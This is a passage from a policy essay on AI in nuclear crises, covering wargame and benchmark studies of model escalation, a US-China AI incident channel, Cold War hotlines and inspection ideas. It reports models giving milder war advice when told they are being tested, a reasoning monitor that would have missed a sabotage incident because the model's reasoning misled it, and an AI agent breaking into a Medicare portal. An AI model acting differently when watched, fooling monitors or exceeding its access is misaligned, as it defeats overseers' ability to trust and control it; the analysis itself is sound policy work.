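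The models also had as long to think with a deadline as without one. The deadline meant that the game would end on a certain turn and the side with less territory would lose. The result therefore shows how a model behaves when it faces a last chance to avoid losing, which is closer to the fear that leads a state to attack preventively than to the time pressure on a president who has ten minutes to decide.

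The games simulated accidents at nuclear levels by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more severe one without telling the opponent. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. Three times a player ended up launching an all-out nuclear war, and Payne attributes two of these to accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 further than it had chosen to go. Players could tell their opponents that an action had been an accident, but some kept quiet to benefit from looking reckless.

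A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. They chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so different models can't explain the whole gap. Payne's rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, whereas the Jensen study asked separate questions with no winner or loser. Payne's games also offered many chances to use a weapon, with about 31 decisions in an average game, counting both players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be about 47 per cent, so a model that looks very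 safe on single questions could still be dangerous in a long crisis.

The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models clearly more likely to choose a nuclear option, by at most about 8 percentage points. The country the models were advising mattered more. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

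Telling a model that it is being tested can change its advice. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 21. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average to 7 and made every model less willing. Armed forces that tell an AI adviser it is being tested may therefore underestimate its willingness to start a war.

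### Do these games tell us anything about leaders?

There are good reasons not to read Payne's 95 per cent as a forecast of what governments would do. A language model has no voters and no family in the target area, and it may treat the exercise as a game. Human leaders have gone through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using the weapons. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to compare with the models', and all of Payne's players were models.

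It is less convincing about advice. A leader who would never let AI decide might still choose from options that AI helped to write, and if nuclear threats keep appearing among those options, they may come to seem normal. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, points out in a reply to Sisson that a person nominally in control of a military system often does little more than give formal approval. But none of these experiments tested whether people follow such advice, a question Jensen and colleagues leave to future research.

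The more likely mistake may happen well below the president. With Maven's help, American forces struck a target about every four minutes in the war with Iran. In a war with China, strikes at that pace could hit a radar or command post that also served China's nuclear forces. An officer could approve the strike without knowing this, and the United States would have crossed one of China's most serious red lines without any discussion in Washington.

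### Could better information prevent a mistake?

AI might also help governments avoid such errors. A good system could warn the officer about the radar, or tell a software fault from an attack sooner than human analysts could. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, for example, a first scan of about 481 million records of its models' work flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. People could not have read that many quickly enough to be useful. A government that could search records on this scale within hours might be able to show a rival that an intrusion had been an accident.

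The same investigation gives reasons for caution. Anthropic's first search, which also relied on AI, had missed one of the four incidents. The company also tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An AI adviser studying a runaway agent's records could be misled in the same way.

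Correct information doesn't help if people under pressure misread it. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but some of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain had only a few minutes to decide, and he believed he could lose his ship if he waited longer.

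## How could states make their AI red lines clearer to each other?

The crew of the *Vincennes* tried to warn the airliner before shooting it down. They sent most of their warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the pilots may not have realised that the few on a civilian frequency were meant for them. A warning helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act in time. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but they have not said publicly who would be at either end of it.

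### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same arrangements the next day but wrote "AI" each time, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which quotes both texts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence". The difference probably has no practical effect, but it is an awkward start for an arrangement meant to prevent misunderstandings.

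American officials proposed a way to report AI incidents during trade talks in New York shortly before the summit, when Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

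The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the plan more fully on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also expected each side to have a direct way to alert the other to serious incidents. China's public summary mentioned only the technology's risks and benefits, the next exchange and the channel.

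That exchange was due in November. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety and says AI must always remain under human control, but the article mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. There appears to be no public record of a separate AI exchange by early December, or of the channel opening. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. But they did publicise other work, such as the first meeting of a new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November and announced by China's commerce ministry (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

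EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists what the public statements left out: who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident and what either side should do after an alert. If the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent broke into had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether a theft of health statistics was serious enough to report. Bessent wants swift alerts, but a government can't report incidents that its companies haven't found yet.

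It is also unclear which officials would answer. Economic officials have led the talks so far. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI, while in Washington the White House, State Department and Pentagon share responsibility, according to AsiaOne. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese missile-warning network, a message about it might have to pass through several of these offices before reaching an officer who could use it.

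### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Lonergan assesses the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power, and nobody could enforce or verify them. The best-known confidence-building measures come from the Cold War.

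During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. It carried text instead of speech, which gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested it every hour.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. The United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards the ship. Soviet vessels nearby would see them coming, so President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain where they were going and why. Soviet crews could check his explanation by watching where the aircraft went.

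The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for sailors rather than leaders. American and Soviet ships had been following each other closely and practising attacks on one another, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement banned ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's vessels, and required ships watching a formation to stay clear of it. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so captains still had to judge how close they could safely come.

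Dangerous encounters became less common, though they did not stop. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Soviet Union said the Americans were in its territorial waters, while the United States claimed a right to pass through. The crews on both sides knew what was happening, so better communication would not have prevented the collisions.

Lonergan thinks we can learn something about AI from this history, but that today's politics and the technology itself create new difficulties and opportunities. She sees the same mixture of rivalry and shared concern. Both governments want the military advantages of AI, but China warned in 2021 that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation.

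The annual naval meetings would be fairly easy to copy. American and Chinese specialists could review an incident months later, with full records and no crisis under way. The rules for captains would be harder to adapt. A sailor can see a gun pointing at his ship, but a network administrator may not be able to tell whether an intruder is spying, preparing an attack or there by mistake. Navies also control their own ships, while private companies run many of the most capable AI agents.

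The United States and China have a poor record of using their existing communication channels. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. A channel for AI might avoid some of this delay if junior staff could exchange a standard technical notice without approval from their superiors.

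Even a prompt notice can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the radar crews had not received the information.

Perry World House is more optimistic about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than about most other arms control. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to stay useful for years. Some testing standards are also already public because companies developed much of the technology, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

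### Rules for cyberattacks and nuclear command

The most specific proposals come from Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, the two members of the US-China expert dialogue who warned of decisions being made in minutes. Jiang wants the two countries to agree that AI must never attack nuclear command systems on its own. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems or on strategically important infrastructure.

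Both rules would reduce the risk that a machine starts a crisis by itself. But they don't prohibit an attack that a person orders, and the victim can't see whether an officer on the other side approved each step. Violations of a ban on all interference with nuclear command, by people or machines, would be easier to judge because the victim would only have to prove the interference.

That broader ban would require an attacker to give up more. A state that wanted to disable its rival's warning system before a first strike would gain the most from breaking it. The United States might also object, because its plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war could include attacks on an enemy's command system. A ban that covered spying would be almost useless, since neither government is likely to stop trying to learn whether the other is about to launch.

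For other cyberattacks, Jiang proposes protecting energy, finance and health care. Biden set a loose precedent in June 2021, when he gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits. Critics worried that Moscow would treat everything not on the list as open to attack. Still, a rule about targets is easier to monitor than one about how closely a human supervised the software, because hospital staff can tell when their computers have stopped working.

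Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same phrase for very different amounts of autonomy. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have taken a more modest approach with a pair of glossaries. American experts defined the terms in Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, and Chinese experts defined them in the other. Negotiators can use the pair to find out what the other side means by a term, though the glossaries don't settle which definition is right.

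A promise of human control might be worth keeping even if nobody can check it. A government that requires an officer to approve cyberattacks is less likely to start one by accident, whatever its rival does. But a state will be most tempted to break the promise if it expects its opponent to let software respond at once, because waiting for a human could mean losing the first exchange.

### Notices and protected data centres

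Jiang's proposed military hotline would let a government tell another that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The government receiving the notice could compare it with its own records, such as logs of when the intrusion happened and which computers it came from. But it could not check the claim about intent, so an attacker could falsely report an accident to gain an hour's delay.

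The United States and Russia have had a channel for cyber incidents since 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American presidential election. Governments can use such a channel to make accusations quickly, but the accused government can still deny them, as Russia continued to do.

States could also agree not to attack certain data centres. Under a 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. A similar list for computing could cover sites that serve hospitals, banks or the public. A missile strike on a listed site would be obvious, but a state could also cheat by moving military work into a protected building. An attacker would then claim that the site had lost its protection, and outsiders would struggle to check whether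 this was true.

Publishing a list of the data centres that support nuclear forces would be too dangerous, but the two governments could promise to keep missile warning and nuclear command out of commercial data centres. This would make an attacker less likely to disable a nuclear system by mistake, without revealing where those systems are. But neither side could verify the promise without inspecting the other's networks, and an attacker that believed it might be more willing to bomb the commercial sites.

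### Inspecting computing sites

Inspections address a different fear, that a rival is secretly racing towards superintelligence. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the models they are training. Inspectors could then take a sample of the chips and check the snapshots against the owner's account of what it trained.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose the owner of a site with 100,000 chips is secretly using 1,000 of them for a forbidden project. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 1,000. If the project uses only 100 chips, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. A large training run would therefore be hard to hide at a known site, but inspectors can't use this method to find a site that nobody has declared, or a breakthrough that needs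 few chips. They also couldn't easily use it to tell how much of the research AI was doing, which is the red line that MAIM's defenders care about most.

The leading state would gain most from cheating if a hidden project could give it a decisive lead. The trailing state might gain more from the inspections, since its inspectors could learn how the leader builds its systems. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting much smaller, with the two sides exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. He warns that distrust could hinder even this exchange.

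### Signals of restraint

The leading state could also try to show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy its rivals. In the theory that Patell and Guest draw on, a signal is informative if an aggressive state would find it too expensive to fake. Mobilising troops can show resolve because a bluffing government might not want to pay for it.

Signalling restraint is harder, because an aggressive government could easily promise restraint and then break the promise once it had the advantage. If it valued domination at 100, its rivals would have reason to believe the promise only if the government would lose more than 100 by breaking it.

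Rivals can see whether the government has passed a law or published rules for its AI models, but not whether it will follow them later. Patell and Guest point out, however, that the restraint might only need to be temporary. If China expected to catch up within three years, it would need reassurance only until then. They also note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes put stability ahead of the best chance of winning when it shaped its nuclear forces. But rivals can count missiles, and it is much less clear what they could check in software.

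### What a clearer line might look like

The example below is invented, and no government has proposed it. It is meant to be less vague than most statements about AI, so it names an act that the victim could detect.

| Part of the line | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Changing, blocking or delaying data in the other state's missile-warning or nuclear command networks, whether a person or an AI system does it |
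| Evidence | The victim's records of the change, and technical signs linking it to computers or software under the other state's control |
| Channel | A military duty officer, available at all hours, who must acknowledge a notice within five minutes and give a first explanation within fifteen |
| Range of responses | If the interference stops at once, a joint investigation; if it continues, measures from sanctions to disabling the computers responsible; if it accompanies an armed attack, any response, including force |

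An adversary could copy plans of the network, which the wording allows, and then hide dormant code in the network without changing any warning data. In a crisis, the code might delay radar data by a few seconds, which would look like an ordinary fault. When the victim complained, the adversary could acknowledge the notice within five minutes, blame a runaway agent and promise to investigate. It would have kept to the timetable and gained a quarter of an hour in which the victim could not trust its radars. It would also have learned from the complaint what the victim could detect.

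The victim could close the first gap by forbidding anyone to enter the network. But that would ban spying, and a government that caught a spy would have to either punish an act it commits itself or leave the breach unpunished. The victim could close another gap by demanding an explanation within five minutes, but often nobody would know the answer by then. And the adversary could still attack a power station that supplied the networks instead of the networks themselves.

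The sample red line would still help with accidents, though it would do much less to stop a government that had decided to attack. For example, an American officer who learned that an AI agent had entered a Chinese warning network would know whom to call and what to say.

### False notices

The first objection to an incident channel is that a rival will lie or stay silent. How much this matters depends on how often the rival reports accidents and how often it lies about attacks. Suppose a government finds a rival's AI agent in its network and thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. Suppose also that the rival reports every accident, and that when it attacks, it falsely claims an accident one time in five. If the rival reports an accident, the chance of an attack falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent.

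If companies find only half of their accidents in time to report them, a notice lowers the chance that an incident was deliberate only to about 29 per cent, and silence raises it to about 62 per cent. An honest government that missed an accident could then look guilty because it had a working channel and sent no notice. Making companies detect and report incidents faster may therefore improve the channel more than any rule diplomats could add.

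A notice is also more convincing if the victim can check part of it. A government could name the computers running the agent and the minute it would shut them down, and the victim could watch the intrusion end. This resembles Johnson's 1967 message about the aircraft. The shutdown would remove an immediate danger, but it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, since an attacker might also stop after getting what it wanted.

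### Inspectors as spies

Governments have good reason to distrust inspections. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Inspectors in a data centre might likewise learn how to steal a model or where to plant malicious code, and a map of the cooling and power systems would help anyone planning to bomb the site.

Some of this exposure exists already, because satellites can find a large data centre without its owner's help. Inspectors can also work with limited access. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, they could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors might be able to check a sample of chips with similar protections, but nobody has shown that this would keep a frontier model secret from a determined foreign government. New START expired in February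 2026 without a successor, so the political conditions for new inspections are poor.

### The danger of being trapped

A public red line can force a leader to choose between carrying out a threat and looking weak, as Obama found in Syria. A leader who states a range of responses can start with a mild one and still keep the promise, but this doesn't help if the public expects the harshest one.

A government can also deliver its warning in private. In October 1962 Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which made it easier for both sides to end the Cuban crisis without appearing to give in. Secrecy could also let a president decide that a break-in at a Chinese or American warning centre had been an accident, without first persuading voters. But private warnings are easier to dismiss as bluffs, and they can't guide people who were never told about them, including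 the engineers whose AI agent might cross the line.
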